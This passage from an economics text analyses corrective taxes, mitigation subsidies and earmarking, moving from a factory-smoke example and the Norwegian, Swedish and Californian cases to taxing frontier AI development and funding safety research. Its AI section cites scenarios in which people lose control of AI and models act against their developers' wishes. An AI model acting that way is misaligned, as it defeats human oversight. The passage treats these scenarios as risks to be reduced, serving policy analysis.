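But each firm would do even better if it left the other nine to pay. The nine would reduce the research to an m of about 0.34, since they would no longer count the tenth firm's savings. The tenth firm would still use the method and keep about £182 a week, because it had no research to pay for. Every firm has the same incentive to leave, so a voluntary body may never form, or may shrink once it has.

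The members could keep their results secret to give firms a reason to join. But then a factory outside the group would keep producing soot it could have avoided at no extra cost to anyone. A law that made every firm contribute would avoid this waste. Joint research can therefore replace the subsidy if the firms that benefit are either few enough to organise or all required by law to pay, and if little of the benefit goes to anyone else. Where other industries or later inventors also gain, even a body that includes every firm in the industry does too little research.

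When spillovers are so large that no firm expects a profit, there is a case for the government to do or commission the research. The United States does much of its energy research in national laboratories, which the Department of Energy owns and companies or universities run. Where firms expect some profit, Jaffe and colleagues see an advantage in subsidising their research instead, because firms may know better than officials which technologies will sell. Government laboratories and firms can also work together under formal research agreements.

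The record of American energy research is mixed. Jaffe and colleagues cite one study that found enormous waste in the breeder reactor and synthetic fuel programmes of the 1970s, and another that found significant benefits from solar research in the same period. In 2001, the National Research Council reviewed two decades of government work on energy efficiency and fossil fuels. It found that only a handful of programmes had been highly valuable, but that their benefits appeared to justify the cost of all the others. The successful programmes seem to have involved many firms or consortia, not just individual contractors, but Jaffe and colleagues caution that there were too few cases for strong conclusions.

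When a government suddenly increases funding for a field, it may not get more research at first, because training a scientist takes years and some of the money goes on higher pay for the people already in the field. Jaffe and colleagues suggest paying for training as well. In the example, research becomes more expensive only because the easy improvements come first. If higher pay also raises the price, the government will get less than m = 0.4 for its £691 a week.

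## Setting the tax, the subsidy and the budget together

If research costs more than planned and the ten factories end up with a less effective method, their harm tax can stay the same. A tax on hours would have to change, because the rate of £36 an hour is right only for a filter that catches 40 per cent of the soot.

In the original example, a public body buys the filter and the government taxes the hours. Each hour then does £60(1 − m) of harm, and the best tax per hour equals that harm. At that tax, the owner runs for 40 + 60m hours.

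| Mitigation (m) | Best tax per hour | Hours (x) | Tax revenue | Cost of mitigation | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 2,400 | 0 | 800 |
| 0.2 | 48 | 52 | 2,496 | 192 | 1,160 |
| 0.4 | 36 | 64 | 2,304 | 768 | 1,280 |
| 0.6 | 24 | 76 | 1,824 | 1,728 | 1,160 |

The best filter also depends on the tax. It satisfies m = x/160, so a higher tax, which shortens the factory's week, calls for a smaller filter. Suppose one ministry sets the tax, another buys the filter, and each responds to the other's last decision. If the tax starts at 60, the second ministry buys a filter with m = 0.25. The first then cuts the tax to 45, the second buys a larger filter, and the tax falls to about 39 and then 37. They end up at a tax of 36 and m = 0.4 without coordinating, but only because welfare in this example has a single peak.

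If the ministries stop responding to each other, one mistake reduces welfare much more than the other. With the filter at 0.4 and the tax still at 60, welfare is 992, a loss of 288. If the government lowers the tax to 36 and then cancels the filter, welfare falls to 512, a loss of 768.

### When more mitigation doesn't mean a lower tax

The tax falls here because the filter makes every hour cleaner. Some mitigation removes a fixed amount of harm instead. Suppose the public body opens a free laundry that washes the same number of sheets each week, however long the factory runs. If m now measures the size of the laundry, it spares the families £2,400m and costs £4,800m². The best size is m = 0.25, which spares them £600 and costs £300.

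An extra hour of smoke still does £60 of harm, so the tax stays at 60. Welfare is 800 with the tax alone, −700 with the laundry alone, and 1,100 with both. Both are still needed, but the two ministries can now decide separately, because the laundry adds 300 at any tax rate and the right tax is 60 with or without it.

Mitigation can even raise the right tax. Suppose a dirty railway runs past the street, so the families already dry everything indoors, at a cost of £5,000 a week. Factory smoke makes no difference to them, so the right tax on the factory is zero. The factory runs for 100 hours, and welfare is 5,000 − 5,000 = 0. Now suppose the council can clean up the trains for £300 a week. The families can then use their washing lines again, but each hour of factory smoke does £60 of damage to washing hung outside. With a tax of 60, the factory runs for 40 hours and welfare is 3,200 − 2,400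 − 300 = 500. If the tax stays at zero, the smoke would do £6,000 of damage to washing hung outside, which is more than the £5,000 cost of drying indoors. The families therefore keep drying indoors, and the council has wasted its £300.

All three cases follow one rule. Let Hₓₘ be the change in the marginal harm of an hour as mitigation increases. If the government always sets the best tax for the mitigation it has, then for small changes

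change in t per unit of m = Hₓₘ × B''/(B'' − Hₓₓ)

Here B'' is the slope of the owner's marginal benefit (−1 in the example), and Hₓₓ is how fast the marginal harm rises as hours increase (zero in the example). The fraction is positive at any ordinary peak of welfare, so the tax moves in the same direction as the marginal harm. For the filter, Hₓₘ is −60 and the fraction is 1, so each extra tenth of the soot it catches lowers the tax by £6. If each hour did more damage than the last, the fraction would be below 1 and the tax would fall by less, because a cleaner factory runs longer and the extra hours raise the marginal harm again.

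### Should the tax pay for the mitigation?

At the first-best, the tax raises £2,304 a week and the filter costs £768, leaving £1,536. If the government spent this remainder on a better filter and kept the tax at 36, welfare would fall from 1,280 to about 868. The filter would catch about 69 per cent of the soot, and the harm would fall from £2,304 to about £1,180, so the government would spend an extra £1,536 to prevent about £1,124 of harm.

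It does better if it also lowers the tax to match the cleaner smoke. With a tax of about £23 and m at 0.61, revenue and spending are both about £1,790, and welfare is about 1,147. Lowering the tax further, to £19, raises welfare slightly, to about 1,172, because the fund has less money to overspend. No policy that spends exactly what the tax raises can achieve higher welfare than this.

The revenue measures the harm that remains, priced at the margin. The right budget depends on how much harm the next pound of mitigation would prevent. These are different quantities, and they can move in opposite directions, as they do when the price of the filter changes:

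| Cost of the filter | Best m | Best tax | Tax revenue | Right budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,800m² | 0.2 | 48 | 2,496 | 312 |
| 4,800m² | 0.4 | 36 | 2,304 | 768 |
| 3,600m² | 0.67 | 20 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 2,400m² | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2,400 |

In the third row, the revenue happens to equal the right budget. In the last row, the government should spend the most but the best tax raises nothing, so a fund that depended on the tax would be empty. If the government had no other source of money, it would have to keep a tax of about £21 an hour just to pay for the filter, and welfare would be about 2,321 instead of 2,600.

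### What earmarking is good for

Earmarking means reserving a tax's revenue for a specific purpose. The table is a strong argument against earmarking all the revenue for mitigation, but it assumes that a government can set whatever tax it chooses and keep to any budget, and real governments can do neither.

A government needs consent for a tax, and earmarking the revenue may help win it. People who distrust the treasury may accept a tax on smoke if they can see the money going into filters. The factory owners may accept it too, because some of the money comes back to them. Hagem, Holtsmark and Sterner (2012), in *Mechanism design for refunding emissions payment*, suggest that returning the fees to the polluting industry may make a charge easier for policymakers to accept than an ordinary tax. If the choice is between an earmarked tax with welfare of 1,147 and no policy with welfare of −1,000,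 the earmarked tax is much better despite its waste.

Earmarking also helps a government keep its promises. A shipowner who orders a cleaner engine that needs a public grant wants to know that the grant will still exist when the engine arrives. Earmarking can also protect the filter from a finance minister who needs savings. In the example, a government that lowers the tax because of a filter and then cuts the filter ends up at 512, which gives this argument some force.

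Protection of this kind doesn't require all the revenue, and in the example a third would be enough. But the right share changes with the price of mitigation, from an eighth of the revenue in the first row of the table to all of it in the third row. It seems better to fix the budget at £768 a week for several years and let the tax revenue go into general funds, though voters may find that less reassuring.

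### When public money costs more than its face value

The analysis so far assumes that raising £1 of public money costs society £1. But most governments get much of their revenue from taxes on wages and sales, which discourage people from working and buying things. Raising another £1 from these taxes may cost society £1.25 once these losses are included. Economists call this figure the marginal cost of public funds.

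Economists disagree about how to measure the marginal cost of public funds, and even about whether it exceeds one. On one view, it equals one in a well-designed tax system, because taxes that discourage work also redistribute income, and at the margin the gain from redistribution offsets the loss from discouraging work.

Suppose it is k = 1.25, a figure chosen only for illustration. Each pound from the factory tax then saves 25 pence by replacing other taxes, and each pound spent on the filter costs 25 pence extra:

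W = B(x) − H(x, m) − C(m) + (k − 1)(tx − C(m))

The public body should now stop improving the filter when the last pound prevents £1.25 of harm, not £1. In symbols, k × C'(m) = −Hₘ. The best tax becomes

t = 60(1 − m)/k + (k − 1)x/k

The first term is the marginal harm divided by the cost of funds, and the second is there only to raise revenue. Solving the two equations gives about 54 hours, m = 0.27 and a tax of about £46, made up of £35 for the harm and £11 for revenue. The tax goes up, spending on the filter falls from £768 to about £352, and even more of the revenue should go elsewhere. Each pound raised by a corrective tax could have replaced a pound of some other tax, so spending it on mitigation costs as much as spending any other tax revenue.

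In their 2003 paper, Fullerton and Wolverton find the same pattern for the two-part instrument. In their model, the government has to pay for public services, cannot charge everyone a fixed sum, and cannot tax the dirty good. It taxes everything people earn and gives part of it back when they spend their money on the clean good. Let D be the harm from £1 worth of the dirty good. In the simplest case, the subsidy, as a share of the price the buyer pays, is

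D/k

and the tax, as a share of take-home pay, is

D/k + (1 − γ)/ε

The symbol γ is the value to society of an extra pound of private income, measured in public money, and is between 0 and 1. ε measures how readily people give up leisure for goods when leisure becomes more expensive. If the harm is 20 pence per pound and k is 1.25, the subsidy falls from 20 to 16 per cent.

The optimal refund is smaller than in the first-best when a government is short of money. Fullerton and Wolverton show that whether the deposit is larger depends on what one counts as the deposit. The whole tax is higher than in the first-best, but the part that corrects for pollution is lower, at D/k, the same as the refund.

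These formulas assume that the clean and dirty goods are equally good substitutes for leisure. If people mostly use the clean good on their days off, subsidising it encourages them to work less, so the subsidy should be smaller and might even become a tax. Cleaner air can also affect how much people work. If it leads them to work more, they pay more income tax, which is a reason to tax pollution more heavily. If it leads them to work less, the pollution tax should be lower.

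### Norway and Sweden return the charge in different ways

Norway and Sweden both charge for emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that come from engines and furnaces, cause acid rain and damage people's lungs. Both countries return the money to the polluters, but on different terms.

Sweden's charge on pollution began in 1992 with large combustion plants, which measure their emissions continuously. Sterner and Höglund's *Output-Based Refunding of Emission Payments* describes how the revenue goes back to these plants in proportion to their output of energy. A plant that pollutes less than average per unit of energy gets back more than it pays. This divided the industry's opposition, because about half the firms stood to gain.

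Norway introduced a tax on NOx in 2007, at about 15 kroner a kilogram. The following year, 14 industry organisations signed an agreement with the state. Firms that joined paid a lower charge into the industry-run NOx Fund instead of the tax. The fund spends the money on grants for cleaner engines, catalytic converters and similar equipment. Measuring a ship's exhaust at sea is difficult, so the fund pays for equipment that it can check. According to the fund's figures, shipping, fishing and industry on land paid 4 kroner a kilogram until 2018, when the charge rose to 6. Oil and gas producers paid 11 and then 12.

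To apply both schemes to the street example, suppose many small factories together have the same costs and benefits as the original one. Each buys its own filter and pays a charge on every hour's worth of soot it lets out.

| Scheme | Charge | Hours (x) | Mitigation (m) | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury keeps the revenue | 60 | 64 | 0.4 | 1,280 |
| Refund for filters, as in Norway | 27 | 89 | 0.59 | 1,078 |
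| Refund by output, as in Sweden | 60 | 100 | 0.625 | 875 |
| Treasury keeps the revenue, low charge | 20 | 83 | 0.17 | 581 |

The second and third rows use the best charge for each scheme. Under the Swedish refund, each factory pays £22.50 on the soot from an hour of running and gets £22.50 back for running that hour. The charge therefore does not shorten the week, and the outcome is the same as when a public body buys the filter and there is no tax. The Norwegian refund shortens the week somewhat. It leaves slightly less soot than the £60 tax with a charge less than half as large, but it also pays for too much filtering.

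The last row shows why a government might choose a refund anyway. If the industry can block any ordinary tax above £20, either refund is better than the ordinary tax the government can pass. The gap between the two refunds depends on the example's assumption that soot rises in direct proportion to hours.

Grieg, Bruvoll and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluering av fritak for betaling av avgift på utslipp av NOX*, an evaluation for Norway's environment ministry, report that NOx emissions from businesses liable for the tax fell from about 160,000 tonnes in 2007 to about 90,000 in 2022. They attribute much of this fall to the agreements and calculate that emissions would otherwise have been considerably higher. In the ten years to 2024, emissions fell by 48 per cent in domestic shipping and 33 per cent in oil and gas. But they also fell by 58 per cent in road traffic, which pays neither the tax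 nor the charge, so some of the fall in shipping might have happened anyway.

Grieg and colleagues put the lost tax revenue at about 2 billion kroner a year. The scheme also moves money from the oil industry, which pays the higher charge, to everyone else. Grieg and colleagues conclude that the current agreement cuts emissions most and is the surest way to reach the target. But they also conclude that a plain tax with no exemption would be the most cost-effective policy and the best alternative. Norway has never tried such a tax long enough to test this.

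The fund's marginal cost of mitigation has also risen. According to NOx-fondet's annual report for 2019, each kilogram now costs more to remove, partly because firms have already carried out many of the measures and partly because new projects often cut greenhouse gases as well. The charge stayed the same from 2008 to 2017, then rose three years in a row. In economic theory, the fund should compare each project with the harm it prevents. In practice, the agreement limits total emissions, and the fund has to find projects that will keep its members within that limit.

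In April 2026, Norway's finance ministry published a consultation on whether to abolish the tax, perhaps from 2028 (Finansdepartementet, *Avvikle eller videreføre avgift på NOX*, 2026). The rate had reached 26.94 kroner a kilogram, but almost everyone was exempt. The ministry expected the tax to raise about 45 million kroner in 2026, and valued the exemptions in 2025 at 1,710 million kroner. It argues that the tax was meant to meet Norway's international commitments, and that Norway has met them. Emissions in 2024 were 43 per cent below their 2005 level, compared with a commitment of 23 per cent. The ministry also expects to meet a stricter limit planned for 2030, although its forecast assumes that the tax continues.

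A Pigouvian tax should last as long as another kilogram does harm, whether or not the country has met a target. A better argument for abolishing it would be that the remaining harm is too small to justify the cost of collecting the tax.

Norsk Industri (2026), an industry federation, warned in its reply that ending the tax early could stop some projects that the fund has agreed to support. Firms pay the charge that finances the fund only to avoid the tax, so they would have no reason to pay it if the tax ended.

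### California's cigarette tax and its campaign

In November 1988, Californians voted for Proposition 99, which added 25 cents to the tax on a packet of cigarettes from the following January. It also reserved 20 per cent of the new revenue, or 5 cents a packet, for an anti-smoking media campaign and other education about tobacco (Hu, Sung and Keeler, 1994, *Tobacco Taxes and the Anti-Smoking Media Campaign*).

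*The impact of California Proposition 99, a major anti-smoking law* (Hu, Bai and Keeler, 1994) reports that cigarette consumption in January 1989 was about 25 per cent below the level expected without the tax. By December it was 9.5 per cent below the earlier trend. The January figure may partly reflect smokers who had stocked up before the price rose.

Hu, Sung and Keeler (1995), in *Reducing cigarette consumption in California*, fitted a statistical model to quarterly sales from 1980 to 1992 to separate the effect of the tax from that of the campaign. They estimated that between the third quarter of 1990 and the end of 1992 the tax reduced sales by 819 million packets and the campaign by 232 million. Their earlier working paper gave the same figure for the campaign but 1,333 million for the tax. The larger number probably covers all four years since the tax began, because both tax estimates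 would then average a little over 80 million packets a quarter.

The tax prevented about three and a half times as many sales as the campaign, but Hu and colleagues point out that these effects depend on the size of the tax and the amount spent on the campaign. The comparison is therefore not enough to conclude that California should have raised the tax and dropped the campaign. To set the budget, the state would need to know what another million dollars of advertising would achieve.

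The campaign also differs from a filter, because advertisements that persuade people to give up smoking reduce the activity, as the tax does. The programme also tries to make workplaces and public places smoke-free, which is closer to mitigation in the sense of less harm to outsiders from the same number of cigarettes.

*The Effect of the California Tobacco Control Program on Smoking Prevalence* (Lightwood and Glantz, 2013) estimates the return on the whole programme by comparing California with 38 states that had no large programme. Each extra dollar of cumulative spending per resident was associated with a fall of about 0.05 percentage points in the share of people who smoke, and with 1.4 fewer packets a year for each remaining smoker. From 1989 to 2008, the programme cost $2.4 billion and saved an estimated $134 billion in health spending (standard error $30.5 billion).

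A return of more than 50 to 1 is hard to believe in full. The estimate is based on 24 annual observations, and California differs from the other states in many ways besides its programme. Some of the savings also went to smokers themselves, so they are not reductions in external harm. But if the true return were only a tenth as large, the programme would still have saved more than $5 for every dollar it cost. The next dollar would have saved less than this average, but the average suggests that a fifth of the revenue was too little to spend on the programme.

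The earmark did not fully protect the money either. In the mid-1990s, California diverted a substantial part of it to other uses. The 5 cents also stayed fixed while prices rose, and the programme's budget fell by 5 cents for each packet that people did not buy because of the programme.

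## Taxing AI development and funding safety work

A government could base a tax on advanced AI development on something it can count, as California did with packets of cigarettes. But California knew a good deal about what smoking does to people, while the worst harm an AI tax would target has never happened.

In the factory model's terms, the activity x is frontier development, meaning work on AI models more powerful than any that exist. One rough measure of it is compute, the chips and machine time that developers use to train, study and run models. Mitigation, m, is safety research, which makes models less likely to cause harm. B(x) is what developers earn, and H(x, m) is the expected harm to everyone else. For a possible catastrophe, expected harm is the loss multiplied by its probability, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of $1 trillion of damage counts as $1 billion, even in a year when nothing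 goes wrong.

AI differs from the factory example in two ways. The factory's profit was the whole benefit of running it, whereas AI may lead to medicines and other discoveries worth far more than developers can charge for them. A tax set without counting that extra value would be too high. Also, when the factory owner cut his hours, he prevented the soot from those hours. A tax that merely delays a dangerous model by six months doesn't prevent the danger, but it gives safety researchers six more months to prepare. The delay is worth more if somebody funds their research during that time.

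### Why a tax on harm isn't enough

A harm tax reached the first-best for the factory under four conditions: the tax fell on the harm, the taxpayer could mitigate, the taxpayer received the whole benefit of mitigating, and the government could measure the harm and collect the money. AI developers can mitigate, since they decide how to train and test their models, but the other three conditions are much harder to satisfy.

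A tax on the harm from a catastrophe would be due only afterwards, when there might be nobody left to collect it. Even a smaller disaster could cost more than any company owns, which is the judgment-proof problem of the factory fire on a far larger scale. American agencies generally value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, and *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies this figure to AI. At that value, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would be a $3,400 trillion loss. A developer worth $1 trillion that ran a 1 per cent chance of causing this would expect to lose $10 billion, while the country would expect to lose $34 trillion.

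The government could instead charge developers for the risk each year, as it might charge the factory owner for having no sprinklers. But if a developer earns $100 billion a year, the charge would take all of it once the annual chance of that disaster passed about 3 in 100,000. A small error in estimating such a tiny probability could decide whether the company stayed open.

A developer also gets only a small part of the benefit of its safety research. If it finds a reliable way to stop models from deceiving people, its competitors can use the method too. The 90 per cent research subsidy for the ten factories assumed a harm tax, which gave every factory a reason to want cleaner smoke. Without a harm tax, the developer in the disaster above has $1 trillion at stake out of $3,400 trillion, or about 0.03 per cent. The subsidy would then have to cover nearly the whole cost, so the government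 might as well commission the research itself.

Developers will do some safety research unprompted, because customers prefer a model that follows instructions, but they will stop when further research would no longer increase their profits.

So the government needs a tax on development, which it can observe, and a separate way to pay for research.

### How much to spend on safety research

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has tried to work out the second of these. He imagines a typical person who divides an income y between consumption, c, and safety spending. Call the spending z, since x already stands for development. Consumption gives the person satisfaction u(c). At the end of the period there is a probability δ(z) that AI kills everyone, and more spending lowers it. V is the value of the rest of life for those who survive, discounted to the present. The person chooses z to maximise

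u(y − z) + (1 − δ(z))V

At the best level of spending, the last dollar is worth as much for the survival it buys as for the consumption it could have bought:

u'(c) = −δ'(z)V

This is the filter condition, C'(m) = −Hₘ, with lives in place of washing. Multiplying both sides by z and dividing by c × u'(c) turns it into a rule for s, the share of income that goes to safety:

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

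Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. The value of life is expressed as a multiple of one year's consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 per person each year, so a $10 million life is worth roughly 180 years of consumption. Jones takes 0.01 as a cautious figure for effectiveness and 1 per cent as the risk, which gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so it could be right to spend at least 1.8 per cent of GDP.

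The rule leaves out how effectiveness and risk change as spending rises, so Jones also solves a fuller model. Its baseline assumes a 1 per cent risk, half of which spending cannot remove. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. The danger arrives after ten years, and future generations are given no weight. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent.

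| Change from the baseline | Best spending (share of GDP each year) | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
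| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The initial risk ranged from 0 to 2 per cent, the share of it that could be removed from none to all, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP and was at least 1 per cent in 65.1 per cent of the runs. It was zero in 33.1 per cent, where the risk was very small or research did little to reduce it. When he raised the maximum initial risk to 10 per cent, the average rose to 20.7 per cent of GDP and zero was optimal in only 12.8 per cent of the runs. Jones's published chapter keeps the conclusion that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases considered.

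These percentages look too high for the value of life used to calculate them. In the baseline, according to Jones's slides from August 2025, spending a year's GDP, or about $85,000 a person, would reduce the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only $25,000 a person. Even the first dollars spent, which reduce the risk most, would return only about 40 cents each, so someone with these values should spend nothing.

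The model seems to reach 15.8 per cent because it has people pay for safety in each of ten years but counts only one year of the consumption they give up. Counting all ten years has the same effect on the answer as dividing the risk by ten. The table's figure of 8.3 per cent of GDP for a 0.5 per cent risk then becomes the answer for a 5 per cent risk. At a 1 per cent risk the best spending is zero, as it is in the original model at 0.1 per cent. The best spending would also be zero in many more of the random runs.

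The spending implied by the rule of thumb also falls. The 1.8 per cent becomes a share of one year's income spread over ten years, or 0.18 per cent a year. For the United States, that is about $56 billion a year.

There is still a good case for heavy spending after this correction, but it depends on a higher estimate of the risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. Anyone who accepts those figures and the baseline's other assumptions should still want to spend 8 per cent of GDP or more. His comparison with Covid-19 doesn't depend on the model. The United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during a pandemic that killed roughly 0.3 per cent of the people it threatened, although, as he says, there is little reason to think this was the right amount.

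### Why the safety budget doesn't give the tax

None of these figures is a tax rate. Jones takes AI development as given and assumes it raises incomes, so his model contains m but not x. To set the tax, a government would need to know how much another unit of development adds to the risk.

The right tax on AI development still depends on safety research. If that research works like the filter, making each unit of development less dangerous by the same proportion, research that cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent would also cut the right tax by a third.

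Jones does consider how much development is worthwhile in an earlier paper, which his 2025 slides summarise. Suppose AI would raise economic growth to 10 per cent a year but came with a one-off chance of killing everyone. Under one standard assumption about how people value extra income, they would accept a 33 per cent chance. If extra income matters less to people who are already rich, they would accept 2 per cent or less. But if AI also halved death rates from disease, even these more cautious people would accept about 25 per cent. These answers differ so much that they could justify a tax close to zero or one high enough to stop development altogether.

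It may also be hard to choose x and m separately. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, points out that most proposals for reducing catastrophic risk would also affect AI development. For example, a rule that requires months of testing before release both mitigates risk and slows development. If a government imposed that rule and also taxed development at the rate suited to untested models, it would be taxing developers for risk that the testing had already removed.

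Lashkari puts all investment in AI at about 1 per cent of US GDP, so the 1 per cent that Jones recommends spending on safety would match it. For comparison, Lashkari estimates American spending on preventing climate change at between 0.6 and 1.2 per cent of GDP.

### What a tax on chips would raise

Jones ends his paper by asking, "Should we tax GPUs and use the revenue to fund safety research?" GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips used for most AI work. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, he again suggested that such a tax could fund safety research, but he has not proposed a rate.

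Suppose, for illustration, that Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, sells $89 billion of data-centre products a quarter. A 10 per cent tax on those sales would raise about $36 billion a year. One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion, by Gilson's figure, and raising that much would take a rate of about 87 per cent, even if customers kept buying as many chips as before, which they wouldn't. Jones's 2025 slides describe $100 billion a year as straightforward to justify, which would take a rate of about 28 per cent. A single country could collect only part of either amount, because Nvidia sells to the whole world.

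The tax revenue and the safety budget need not match, so the gap between $36 billion and $310 billion is not a reason to raise the tax or shrink the budget. If safety research should get more than the tax raises, general taxation can fund the rest. Spending on safety research could hardly reach either sum within a year or two anyway, because training researchers takes time.

### Who should give up compute for safety

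Safety research needs chips as well as money, and a developer has to take those chips from another use. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks which use they should come from.

In the model, a developer starts by using 45 per cent of its compute to serve customers, 5 per cent for safety research and 50 per cent for capability research, which makes its AI more powerful. Over 18 months, its AI systems progress from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. There is a 75 per cent chance that people permanently lose control of AI during that time. A regulator wants to reduce this risk, but customers may lose no more than 11.5 per cent of the services they would have had over the 18 months, and no stage of progress may arrive more than a year late.

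Taking compute for safety work from customers reduces the services they get now but keeps progress on schedule. If the compute comes from capability research instead, safety researchers also gain time before each more dangerous stage, and the same amount of safety compute reduces the danger by 25 per cent more. But each percentage point taken from capability research delays the end of the 18 months by about three days, so customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that will become available when capability research is finished.

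The better source therefore depends on how many of those released chips customers can use. Gan puts the dividing line, called the funding threshold, at 63.5 per cent of all compute. If customers will eventually get more than that share, they are the better source of extra safety compute today. If they will get less, capability research should contribute too.

| Customers' eventual share of compute | Reduction in danger per unit of lost service, customers pay | Same, capability research pays |
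|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 |

When the compute for safety work is taken from services to customers, the regulator can keep safety's share at just under 15 per cent of all compute throughout, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 58 per cent. The same loss of services achieves more if safety gets its compute early. In the best such schedule Gan found, safety starts with more than a third of all compute and returns to 5 per cent halfway through the climb in capability. This schedule lowers the chance of catastrophe to 51 per cent. Early safety findings help against everything that comes later, and customers miss early compute less because the models are still weak.

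These probabilities are judgments about a scenario, not measurements. Both the 75 per cent figure and the judgment that stricter safety rules would reduce it to 40 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Gan treats the 40 per cent as the effect of a 12-month pause and works backwards to estimate how productive safety research must be. If the starting figure is 25 per cent, the same approach lowers it to 14 per cent, and the funding threshold does not change.

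Other assumptions do move the threshold. If customers' satisfaction levels off faster as they get more service, the threshold can rise from 63.5 to 240 per cent, and capability research should then contribute whatever happens later. It should also do so if it starts with more than about 64 per cent of compute. Gan reports from the accounts of Anthropic, a leading developer, that at least 62 per cent of its compute spending in 2025 went to something other than paying customers, and at least 73 per cent in the first half of 2026. The second figure suggests that capability research is the cheaper source, but it isn't conclusive because it includes free users and the company's internal use.

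The limit on lost services is also a choice. The 11.5 per cent amounts to about two months of service, and a government that expected a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe would surely ask customers to give up more. With six times that allowance, the best schedule lowers the chance to 21 per cent if customers can use all the released chips, or 14.5 per cent if they can use none. Both schedules also take compute from capability research.

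In the model's main scenario, a tax that slows capability research helps even without extra safety compute, because existing safety work has longer to produce results. But if safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, slowing down would increase the danger, because the world would spend more months with each dangerous model while safety research made little progress.

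### Chips, training, tokens or revenue

The choice of tax base affects who gives up the compute. A tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, would fall mainly on serving customers. A tax on training compute would fall on capability research, though neither base corresponds exactly to the danger.

| Tax base | Why it might follow the danger | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
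| Chips | More chips allow stronger models and wider use | Charges harmless computing, and misses gains from better software |
| Training compute | Larger training runs tend to produce stronger models | Misses gains from better software, and harm from using finished models |
| Tokens | Wider use gives more chances for misuse | Charges weak and powerful models alike |
| Revenue | Successful developers often have powerful models | Misses a dangerous model that its developer hasn't sold |

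Gan divides the danger into two parts. One comes with each advance in capability, because training a stronger model is risky in itself. The other builds up while people use a model, because each month of use brings new chances for misuse or for the model to act against its developer's wishes. A tax on training compute matches the first part better, and a tax on tokens matches the second.

Both parts grow as models become more powerful. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the increase in capability. A flat charge on each unit of training compute would then be too high for small models and too low for the largest. California's single petrol tax had the same weakness, since its rate was the same for clean and dirty cars. A rate that rose with the size of the training run would work better, though it would need regular revision as developers learned to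 get more capability from the same chips.

Revenue is probably the easiest base to tax, but a revenue tax targets catastrophic risk poorly. Most of Anthropic's compute spending goes to work that earns nothing directly from customers, so the tax would not apply to that work. It could even make things worse by making it less profitable to serve customers, which would tempt developers to move chips into capability research. A tax on tokens that customers pay for would have the same problem.

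For the risk of catastrophe, training compute seems the best of the four if officials can measure it. Research cited by Gan suggests they often could, because large amounts of compute are hard to hide, chip monitoring could verify rules on large training runs, and cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. A tax on chips is a cruder substitute. Like the deposit on bottles, it charges every buyer upfront, as if all chips will go into frontier development, and a hospital or weather service could then claim the money back by showing that it used its chips for something else.

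Electricity use is another possible tax base. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that utility companies already measure how much power and water a data centre uses. It is harder to decide how much of that use to attribute to AI. For example, a search engine may produce data that is later used to train a model, and it isn't clear whether the electricity for the search should count. The government also has to decide whether to tax the developer, the company that offers the model to customers or the owner of the data centre, and any of them may move to a place with lower taxes.

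None of these taxes rewards safety. A developer that doubles its safety research pays as much tax as before, just as the factory owner who installs a filter still pays the same hourly charge. Taxes on chips or training can also make safety research more expensive, because it uses the same machines. If a developer spends $500 million on compute for safety research, a 10 per cent tax adds $50 million to the cost. Refunding the $50 million removes that added cost, but the developer still has too little reason to do research that helps everyone else.

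### Credits, penalties and compute floors

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed a tax credit for AI safety research. A credit addresses m but not x. Without a tax, the ten factories did no research even with a 90 per cent subsidy. AI developers have somewhat more reason to respond to a credit, since unsafe products can lose them customers, but that reason is weakest for research on disasters far larger than the company.

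A credit would also pay for work that developers already do. Say a developer spends $100 million on safety research and a 20 per cent credit leads it to spend $110 million. The government pays $22 million for $10 million of extra research. Limiting the credit to increases in spending would cut the cost to $2 million, but developers could then spend less before the credit starts to make the increase look larger. They could also relabel ordinary testing as safety research.

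The legal scholars Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel have proposed tax penalties alongside tax credits, which comes closer to the two-part instrument. How close depends on what triggers the penalty. If the penalty rises with the amount of frontier development, it corrects x while the credit supports m. If developers can avoid the penalty by meeting a safety standard, it works like a negligence rule, and those who take the required care face no penalty however much they develop.

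Faivre and Cen give three reasons for taxing AI: to discourage harm, to share the gains and costs more fairly, and to pay for oversight. They don't argue for a single tax, and they see taxation as an addition to other rules. Their third reason matters most for the theory, because testing and inspection help officials judge how dangerous a model is, and a government that knows this can charge safer developers less. Spending on oversight could therefore turn a crude tax on development into something closer to a harm tax.

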